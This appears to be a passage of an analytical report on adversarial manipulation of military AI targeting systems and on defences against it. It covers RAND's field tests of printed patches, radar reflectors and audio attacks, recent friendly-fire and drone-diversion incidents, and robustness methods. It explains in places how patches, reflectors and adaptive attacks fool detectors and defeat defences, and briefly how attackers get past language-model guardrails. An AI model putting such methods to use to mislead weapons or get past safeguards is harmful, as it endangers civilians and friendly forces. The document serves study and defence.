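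Time matters for the same reason. If an officer has two minutes for each target and finding older satellite images takes ten, even a conscientious officer will approve or reject the target without the images. The officials who stopped the boarding had time to re-examine the intelligence before anyone reached the ship. They would have had less time to respond to an incoming missile or a fast-moving launcher.

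People also make mistakes without AI. The human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps tests were wrong 16% of the time, and a misidentification led to an American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians in August 2021. Software could catch some errors that tired staff miss, and Palantir's new function has reportedly found a few already. Targeting experts have also suggested an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Such a check might have flagged the school at Minab, but it would also give an adversary a reason to add a false school to the map at the site of a real missile store, although the proposal is for a person to review anything the check flags.

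The same report describes American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that foresees a shift from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

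## How feasible are these attacks in war, and have any happened?

Most published attacks on trained models have worked on image files or at short range, in experiments where the attacker also chose the camera and the distance, which an enemy in a war could not do. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined what such an enemy could do to American military systems. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies. When they tried to repeat published attacks, many worked but some did not, and they suspected that the original researchers had cherry-picked some of their results.

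### RAND's tests

The team imagined American forces searching for one valuable enemy asset. Software analyses aerial and radar images and intercepted communications, combines the results and passes any detection to a person for review. The team assumed that the enemy can hide the asset only by changing physical objects or its own signals, because an intruder inside American networks could launch more destructive attacks than altering a few pixels.

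They first measured how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small classifier on a standard collection of everyday images, which it labelled correctly 73% of the time, and then attacked it, varying how much information the attacker had.

| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal numbers | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
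| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the target model did only ten percentage points worse. But the attacker could alter every pixel of the image file, and the team noted that the images may have been so alike that any substitute model would closely resemble the original.

The field test went much worse for the attacker. The team drove a Jeep around a site in the high desert, with and without printed patches, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors. Digital versions of the patches had cut detection almost to zero. The printed ones confused the detectors at low altitude, and at 100 feet two of the models detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly 100 feet the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve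 the pattern. A real surveillance aircraft might fly at 25,000 feet and watch from 250 kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that fooling it would take a patch at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding a moving truck.

Hiding a vehicle from video is harder still. Even a patch that fooled the detector in 99% of frames would fail on average once every 100 frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would spot the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds, often enough for other software to track it.

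The radar and audio tests were simulations or used recordings. A metal reflector one foot wide, added digitally to vehicles in radar images, lowered a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its average precision back to 56%. A bright reflector would also attract an analyst's attention.

For audio, the team used software that identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, while adding ordinary static reduced it to 56%. Lowering the sampling rate slightly, a change that people couldn't hear, reduced it to 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the sophisticated attack's inventors had designed it to fool transcription software. It still supports the team's broader point that an enemy can often achieve more with an easy, crude method.

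### Does the finding apply to false attacks?

The RAND team left false positives for future work, partly because of limited time and money and partly because their sponsor preferred it. Some of their reasoning carries over to an adversary who wants a weapon to fire at the wrong thing, but the calculation about video works in reverse. Let $p$ be the chance that a pattern fools the detector in any one frame. Over $n$ frames,

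$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = p^{n}, \qquad P(\text{false target at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^{n}.$$

A pattern that hides someone in 99% of frames has a 37% chance of hiding them for 100 frames in a row. A pattern that creates a false target in only 1% of frames has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 frames. A weapon that fired on a detection in a single frame would therefore be easy to provoke. Designers have good reason to make it wait for the same detection in most of a second's frames, which would make it much harder to provoke. These figures, like RAND's, treat each frame as an independent chance. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a pattern that fails in one will usually fail in the next.

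The reflector's conspicuousness also helps an attacker create a false target, since the target is meant to be noticed. Human review is a bigger obstacle here than when hiding a real target. In RAND's scenario, people look only at what the software has flagged, so they see false targets but not the real ones it missed. They can catch a false target if they look at the original image and the weapon, unlike an autonomous one, waits for their decision.

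An adversarial input may also work only once. After the deployer discovers it, developers can retrain the model on it. The RAND team expected a fix to take days to weeks to develop and only hours to distribute as a software update. False positives are easier to notice than missed targets, so they should get fixed sooner. That would stop an adversary from making the deployer waste ammunition for months, but it wouldn't stop one who needed only a single incident, such as a shooting at a market.

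David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, was more worried than the RAND team. Writing in IEEE Spectrum, he accepted that adversarial inputs take a lot of effort to construct and so should be rare in everyday life. But he argued that an enemy has the time and motive to make them, and that armies like to send machines where soldiers would be in most danger, which is often where the enemy has most control over the surroundings. Danks is right about motive and access, but neither helps a camera at 25,000 feet make out a patch. His argument applies better to sentry guns and attack drones, which are much closer to their targets.

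### What an attacker needs in the field

The attacker has to know enough about the model, put something in front of its sensors at the right moment, and find out whether it worked.

Attackers can now learn about a target's model more easily, at least for cheap drones. The RAND team advised protecting a model's internal numbers and training data above all, which is difficult when the weapon comes down in enemy territory. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was an unencrypted civilian module, so an opponent could buy another and run a recovered model on it. An attacker without a captured weapon can start with public models, as Xie and colleagues did when designing their drone-luring umbrellas, and armies now use some of these models too. Public models help much less against a closely guarded system such as Maven. Testing on them can also give misleading results,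 because a pattern that fools one detector may fail on another, as Chen and colleagues' infrared pattern mostly did on YOLOv8.

Whether an adversary can get access to the scene depends on its aim. It can always paint its own trucks. To get civilians shot, it has to place an object with or near them, as Beta did with the turtles, which requires people on the ground. To get the deployer's tanks shot, it might have to alter the tanks themselves. Captured drones and open models don't help an adversary get this access. A radio transmitter can affect a receiver many kilometres away, but armies were already jamming and spoofing satellite navigation before 2022.

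Getting the timing right has become easier against some weapons. The pattern has to be in view, large enough and at a usable angle when the software makes its decision. RAND's surveillance aircraft would rarely be close enough, but a drone that flies into its target keeps filming it as it approaches. Woo and Lee's patches still cut detection scores heavily at 40 metres. But a drone may choose its target from much farther away, where its camera can't make out the pattern. A pattern that the camera can make out only in the last 40 metres might spoil the drone's aim, but it would come too late to affect the choice of target.

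Confirming that a pattern works depends partly on testing it beforehand, which has also become easier because an adversary can use a captured or shop-bought drone before risking anyone in the field. After a real shooting, the adversary could learn a good deal from the news, but it might still not know whether the pattern had caused the shooting or the weapon had made an ordinary mistake.

The changes since 2022 have helped attackers most with learning about a model and testing an attack on it, and least with placing the right object next to the intended victims, which a triggered incident requires.

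### The public record

None of the best-known candidates is a confirmed case of someone causing friendly fire or civilian deaths by manipulating a machine-learning model. In the closest field example, Russia tried to hide parked bombers by covering them with car tyres. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane.

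| Incident | What happened | How strong is the evidence of manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic states and Finland, 2026 | Ukrainian strike drones strayed into NATO countries | Interference with navigation is likely; deliberate steering is alleged |
| Kuwait, March 2026 | Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es | None beyond an Iranian claim that an air raid caused confusion |
| Strait of Hormuz, December 2026 | An American aircraft wrongly targeted an American F-16 | None |
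| Red Sea, December 2024 | The US Navy shot down its own F/A-18 | None |

The Minab strike and the near-boarding of the Chinese ship also count as errors, since there is no evidence that an adversary planted the bad information.

### Drones diverted into NATO countries

In March 2026, three Ukrainian drones came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia but injured nobody and did not affect the plant's output. In May, another crashed at an empty fuel depot in Latvia. Ukraine apologised, and the dispute that followed split Latvia's governing coalition. Prime Minister Evika Silina announced her resignation on May 14, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

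The incidents continued. A NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia on May 19, and NATO jets shot down another drone over Latvia in August. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported at least four more in one night in November.

There is good evidence that Russia interferes with satellite navigation in the region, and Defense News has traced some of the signals to their source. Interference probably sent at least some of these drones off course. *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia* (Rushton) reports that Latvia's military blamed "Russian electromagnetic warfare" for the August drone. It is less clear whether Russia chose where the drones went. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian official accused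 Russia of spoofing the drones so that they would strike Baltic countries. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said investigations had proved that the diversion was deliberate. Ukraine has an interest in that conclusion because the drones were its own. In March, Western officials were still describing the incidents as accidental.

The Estonian case could plausibly have been an accident. The Auvere power station is less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Some targets in this campaign were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. On a flight that long, an error of 5% of the distance would be enough to put a drone over the power station instead of the port. Russian transmitters meant only to protect the port could have caused an error of that size.

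If Russia did steer the drones, this would be the closest publicly known case to a triggered incident. According to UNIAN's summary of a report in *The Times*, nobody had died and the damage was minor, but the political effect was large. The report quotes Martins Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry, who thinks Russia may have found a very cheap way to test NATO's air defences and political decisions. Russia could also see the results, because governments issued public alerts and scrambled jets. It didn't need to fool any learned model, which supports the RAND team's argument that an enemy will often have a simpler method available.

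Poland and the Baltic states have also warned that Russia might attack them with captured Ukrainian drones and blame Ukraine, which would require no adversarial manipulation. Moscow dismisses the warning as "scare stories", according to Reuters' *Poland and Baltics Warn of Russian False-Flag Strikes* (2026). Russia's northern neighbours have tightened security around dams, power plants and gas infrastructure, according to LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'*. Russia could hit a chosen target more reliably by flying a captured drone than by trying to mislead one that Ukraine had launched.

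### Friendly fire in the Iran war

Early on March 2, Kuwaiti time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members ejected safely. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences fired by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter. It was unclear whether the American jets were transmitting the codes that identify them as friendly. A former US fighter pilot found the mistake hard to understand, because an F-15E looks little like an Iranian aircraft. The Kuwaitis were on edge, however, after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s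 Drone Campaign in the Gulf* treats the loss as an example of how hard it is to track aircraft among large numbers of drones.

In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said they had flown two F-5 jets into Kuwait below 50 feet and in radio silence to bomb an American base, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15s. In Binnie's (2026) account, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, they describe the confusion as a result of the raid and mention no plan to cause it. They also dated the raid to the second day of the war, but the F-15s fell on the morning of the third by Kuwaiti time, so the two events may not have coincided. Even if their story is true, the Iranians confused people by attacking them, not by tampering with a recognition system.

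The cause of the December loss is clearer. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that an F-16 pilot ejected on December 4 because another American aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet. This happened after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces. *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an American official described near misses of this kind as common, because pilots have to fly close to incoming drones and missiles. It also describes intercepted messages in which Iranian officials asked who had brought the jet down. If the intercepts are genuine, those officials had not arranged the loss. The messages also suggest that an adversary might learn little about friendly fire it had caused.

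### What the *Vincennes* and the Patriots show

Older accidents suggest which conditions an adversary might try to recreate. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, which had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, for an attacking fighter. They shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. A sailor had also linked the airliner to a military identification signal that probably came from a different aircraft.

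In 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down. According to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and the Patriot's crew lacked training and a necessary piece of equipment. The article connects this accident to the one in Kuwait and to AI, but it gives no evidence that a learned model contributed to either.

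In all three cases, a crew expecting an attack had little time to check an aircraft whose identity was missing or ambiguous. An adversary can launch an attack and might cause the ambiguity by jamming, but it can't easily arrange for the right aircraft to fly past at the right moment. If a trained model were classifying the radar contacts, the adversary could try to mislead the model too, but people and conventional software have made these mistakes without being deliberately misled.

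### Why a real case might go unnoticed

To tell a triggered incident from an ordinary accident, investigators would need the image the weapon recorded and the exact version of the model it was running. They could then cover a suspicious object in the image, rerun the model and see whether the output changed. A drone that transmits no video and explodes on its target may destroy the recording, and perhaps the object as well.

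The deployer might also keep quiet about what it found, because an announcement would tell other enemies that the attack works. The adversary also has reason to stay silent if it hopes to use the method again. Even when there is no attack to hide, it can take a long time to establish publicly what happened. More than three months after the Kuwaiti shootdowns, the claim that one Kuwaiti jet had brought down all three F-15s was still uncorroborated. If outsiders can't establish which weapon fired, they are unlikely to discover that a printed pattern misled its software, and even less likely to prove who put the pattern there.

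How much the lack of a confirmed case tells us depends on how often such incidents would come to light. If $n$ of them had happened, and each had a chance $d$ of becoming public, then

$$P(\text{none public}) = (1-d)^{n}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 10%. The chance that the public knew of no incidents would be 59% after five had happened, but only 4% after thirty. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody is doing this often, but weak evidence that nobody has ever done it. The 10% is a guess, and the true figure would be lower for weapons that keep no recordings.

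## How far can an AI model be made to resist manipulation?

Developers can often make a model resist an attack they have already seen. The RAND team did this by retraining its radar detector on images of the reflector that had fooled it. Alhajjar recommends the same approach for military systems generally, and gives the example of training on pictures of stop signs with stickers. But an adversary can then look for a change that the training images didn't include, and it is harder to prepare a model for changes nobody has tried yet.

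### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training attacks the model throughout its training. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; E\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ again stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The maximum is the adversary's search for the most damaging permitted change. The minimum is the developer's search for the settings that keep that damage as small as possible on average. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews research on robustness, credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with this formulation.

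The program takes a batch of training images, searches for a harmful pattern for each one, then adjusts the model to give the altered images their correct labels. Each adjustment weakens the old patterns, so the program has to search again for the next batch. The search often takes ten steps, each needing about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With the adjustment included, adversarial training then takes about 11 times as much computing as ordinary training.

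Developers can avoid most of that computation by searching for each attack in only one step, but the model may then learn to resist one-step attacks while remaining vulnerable to those found by a longer search. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. A developer who tested only with the one-step attack would think that the training had worked. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that failed in this way in half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and the models labelled about 50% of images correctly under attack. The only method in the comparison that did better needed several times as much computation.

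### What the benchmarks show

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares models defended against manipulated images. It tests them on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, such as trucks and cats. An attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people barely notice. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly when the attacker can alter every one.

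Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported a slightly higher score than the leaderboard's best. They also tested on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 186 defended models, including some for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The permitted change is half as big for ImageNet.

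| Model | Images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 0% |
| Madry's original method (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best on RobustBench (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | CIFAR-100 | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| Best in Bunzel's review (2024) | ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% |

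Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 31 percentage points since 2018, but an attacker can still fool the best models on one image in four. Further gains take much more computing. Wu and colleagues raised their score from 71.3% to 75.0% with a larger model trained for five times as long. Based on their reported speeds, this took about 16 times as much computing. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

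People scored only about 90% on the attacked images in that study. The attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score would therefore be the wrong goal, because a model's answer should change when an attack really alters what the picture shows.

Resistance to attack usually costs some ordinary accuracy. When Bunzel compared defended ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, the defended ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. For a weapon, lower ordinary accuracy may mean more accidents. Let $a$ be the share of images that somebody attacks. Adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only if

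$$a \times (\text{gain under attack}) > (1-a) \times (\text{loss on ordinary images}).$$

The defended ImageNet models averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack. If an ordinary model would get nothing right under attack, adversarial training raises overall accuracy when $a$, the share of inputs attacked, exceeds $8.5/(46.7+8.5)$, or about 15%. Few weapons would face attacks that often. But this calculation counts all errors equally, and a deployer might accept many more scattered mistakes to prevent one massacre at a time and place chosen by an enemy.

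These scores don't directly measure the chance of a triggered incident. They count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so an adversary who needs the label "rifle" would succeed less often. But they cover only faint changes spread over the whole image, while a printed patch or a patterned turtle changes a small area a great deal. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

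### Proving that a change can't succeed

A test can show only that a model resists the attacks the testers tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a particular image. The best-known way to get such a proof for large models is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019.

The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, and asks the model to label them all. The most common label becomes the output. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up, the output can't change as long as the adversary's change is smaller than

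$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2.33, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$.

The proof works because a small change barely affects which noisy images the model receives. These images form a cloud around the original, and the adversary's change $\delta$ shifts the cloud by a distance $\|\delta\|$. If that distance is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the probability of the leading label falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, while that of the runner-up rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. These probabilities become equal when $\|\delta\|$ reaches $R$.

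Take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Then

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16.$$

Now suppose the adversary adds a patch of 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of its three colour channels by 0.5. The patch alters 1,200 values, and its size is

$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{1{,}200 \times 0.5^2} \approx 17.3.$$

That is about 15 times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover the patch. The patch may still fail to fool the model, but that isn't guaranteed.

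More noise would enlarge the radius, but covering this patch with the same probabilities would take a $\sigma$ of about 7.4, which would overwhelm an image whose pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Using more copies wouldn't help enough either. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence would be 0.99993, which gives a radius of only about 1.9. A weapon would also have to label all those copies before it could act on a single frame.

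The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so if the model already labels a tractor as a tank, smoothing can certify that wrong label.

Other methods prove resistance to the faint changes that RobustBench uses, but they can lower accuracy on unaltered images. One small network on the leaderboard provably labels at least 32.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, however an attacker alters them within the limit. The leaderboard's attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.6%, close to the proven minimum. But the network labels only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the score of an ordinary model.

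### Certificates for patches

A different kind of certificate relies on the fact that a patch covers only a small part of the picture, however drastically it changes the pixels there. The system cuts the image into overlapping vertical strips, has the model label each strip separately, and counts each label as a vote. A patch can affect only the votes from the strips it touches.

If each strip is $s$ columns wide, with one strip starting at every column, a patch $m$ columns wide touches at most $m + s - 1$ of them. At worst, every affected strip switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. The label is therefore safe if

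$$n_A - n_B > 2(m + s - 1),$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for the leading label and the runner-up. For an image 224 columns wide, with strips and a patch each 20 wide, the patch touches at most 39 strips. If "tractor" leads "tank" by 150 votes to 60, the worst possible patch would reduce the lead to 111 against 99, and the label would stand. This holds for any colours and any position, even if the adversary knows exactly how the defence works.

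The developer has to decide in advance how large a patch to guard against. Two separate patches of the same size could affect twice as many strips, so a lead of 90 votes would no longer be enough. The method also works only if the rest of the picture shows what the object is. At the resolution of Shrestha and colleagues' aerial images, a truck 2.5 metres wide would span only about 45 pixels, and their two-metre decal would cover 36 of them. Strips that missed the decal would show little of the truck.

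The deeper problem for Alpha's sentry guns is that patch certificates suit distinctions that depend on the whole object, such as between a bus and a tank, much better than those that depend on what someone is holding. If a certificate guaranteed that nothing in an area the size of the turtle could change a villager's label from "unarmed", a real rifle of that size couldn't change it either, and the guns would miss an armed soldier who otherwise looked like the villager.

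### Why many defences failed

Many published defences made attacks harder to find without making the model much harder to fool, an effect researchers call gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of eight levels before the model processes the image. A very slight change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker's search program no direction to follow. A somewhat larger change still reaches the next level and can fool the model.

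An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can get round this. The attacker calculates the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then tests the resulting pattern on the defended model. If the defence adds random noise instead, the attacker averages over many random draws, much as the MIT researchers averaged over viewing conditions for their turtle.

RobustBench lists several defences that failed when others tested them. One from 2020, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, labelled 18.5% of images correctly under the standard attacks and 7.4% when the testers allowed more attempts. Another team used an attack tailored to the defence to cut a related model's accuracy to 0.16%. Two defences published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 labelled fewer than 0.3% of images correctly under attack.

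The standard attacks are a set of four called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. According to *Auto-ART*, its inventors re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that the robustness claimed for many of them was over ten percentage points too high. RobustBench now excludes some kinds of defence, such as those that use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because without a proof of robustness they often just obstruct the attacker's search.

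Standard attacks can still make a new defence look stronger than it is. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a model after adversarial training, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. An adaptive attack reduced that to 73.1%, below the unmodified model's score. The best ImageNet score in Bunzel's review also comes from a MeanSparse model and was measured with AutoAttack alone, so it may be a little high.

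These corrections are much smaller than those of 2019 and 2020. Adversarial training in particular has held up well. A newer attack lowered the score of the RobustBench leader on CIFAR-100 only from 42.67% to 42.66%. Newer kinds of defence deserve more suspicion. For example, the backdoor detector that failed whenever the attacker had adapted to it dates from 2026.

### What DARPA's GARD programme produced

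DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack and better ways of testing them. It was meant to prevent failures like one described by NDTV, in which the right "visual noise" on a bus full of passengers could make an AI system mistake the bus for a tank.

Researchers from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago, MITRE and Two Six Technologies released four main products. Armory is a virtual testbed for running repeatable attacks on defended models. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox collects software for attacking, defending and evaluating models. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors in the real world, which the CIFAR-10 benchmark doesn't measure. Google contributed a set of "test dummies" for researchers to practise finding weaknesses in, each a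 sample defence that represents a common approach.

The programme also passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. NDTV describes GARD as modestly funded and credits it with progress on defences, but most of the products NDTV lists are for testing. They can help a developer discover that a detector fails, but to fix it the developer still has to rely on methods such as adversarial training, which have the drawbacks and gaps described above.

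### Are more capable models harder to fool?

The best evidence that great skill doesn't bring robustness comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early. They blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

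The attacking program played Go poorly and lost even to amateurs. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer. The attack also works on other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and a more thorough one of their own, in which an attacker and a defender took turns training over nine rounds. Both defences stopped the old attacks almost completely. Each row of the table shows a new attacker.

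| Defence | Positions KataGo examined before each move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the attack (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |

The Go program KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions. Letting it examine more reduced the attackers' success but didn't eliminate it, and a weapon may have little time for extra computation. Changing the type of neural network also didn't remove the weakness. Training the attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much computing as training KataGo.

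Go should have been one of the easier settings in which to make an AI robust, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and a player doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary skill to resist attacks. But the attackers could query a copy of KataGo's network without limit. An adversary could do the same with a captured weapon, but probably not with a closely guarded one.

The weakness may well persist. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, and said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms. Shin won by playing well, but a month later the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could beat the best programs by playing in a chaotic, apparently stupid way, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Ke's remark is weaker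 evidence than a controlled test, because 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese report on his livestream, doesn't say which programs or versions people have beaten this way.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger language models were not consistently more robust either, unless developers had trained them for safety. Larger models did learn more from each adversarial example. When attackers and defenders both used more computing power, the attackers gained more at every model size tested, though the trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with larger models.

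*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is more pessimistic. It uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no finite set of guardrails can block every harmful prompt. The argument proves less than it seems to. A filter that rejected all prompts would block every harmful one, so any real limit must concern filters that also let useful prompts through. The unprovable statement in the proof concerns how long a program has to be to output a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev notes that the theorem gives attackers no method for getting past guardrails, and recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails.

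Size seems to help more when developers combine it with adversarial training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the stronger robustness of some image-reading models to adversarial training on web-scale data. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training an attacking language model against several defending ones made the defenders more robust in tests kept separate from the training. An attacker that faces only one kind of defender can settle on a single strong trick, while a varied group forces it to find the weaknesses of each. This addresses the lack of diversity in training that Tseng and colleagues identified in Go.

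That is encouraging for language models that summarise intelligence, but the method would be harder to apply to a target recogniser. The attacker in *GPT-Red* gets no reward for an invalid attack, and a program can easily check whether a text is valid. For a weapon's camera, the program would have to judge whether a pattern would still work once printed and seen at different distances and in different weather. Woo and Lee's street tests showed that simulations have been unreliable at this.

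## What must the whole weapon system have, and how can it be tested?

No known training method makes a model immune to manipulation, so a deployer has to design the rest of the weapon assuming that someone will eventually fool the model. The harm then depends on what else can prevent the weapon from firing when the model mislabels a target, and on how quickly people can stop the weapon.

### How much harm before anyone can stop it?

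Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. It grows with the danger of the task, the time people need to intervene, and the weapon's rate of attack, ammunition and range. Because identical weapons usually share software flaws, he argues that a military should consider the combined damage potential of all weapons of one type operating at once.

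Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one shows how these factors combine. Suppose that $N$ weapons share a flaw and an adversary exposes all of them to it. Each can make $r$ attacks a minute and has ammunition for $m$, and people need $t$ minutes to stop them. The number of wrongful attacks is then at most

$$N \times \min(m,\; r\,t).$$

A hypothetical sentry gun can make two attacks a minute and has ammunition for 40. If an operator stops it after one minute, it makes at most two wrongful attacks. If nobody can reach it for half an hour, it could make 40 before it runs out of ammunition, and twenty such guns could make 800. A more robust model would make the failure less likely but would not change these maximums.

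Scharre compares four weapons that hunt for enemy radars. Two exist, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy, and two are hypothetical. All four could use the same sensor and recognition software.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Time in the air | Harm if the software mistakes a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The operator | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, close to where the operator aimed |
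| Harpy | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One wrong target, anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that asks for approval | The operator | Hours | One missile astray, after which the operator can stop |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many wrong targets as it has missiles |

Operators who learn that a Harpy has hit the wrong target can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall the ones already flying.

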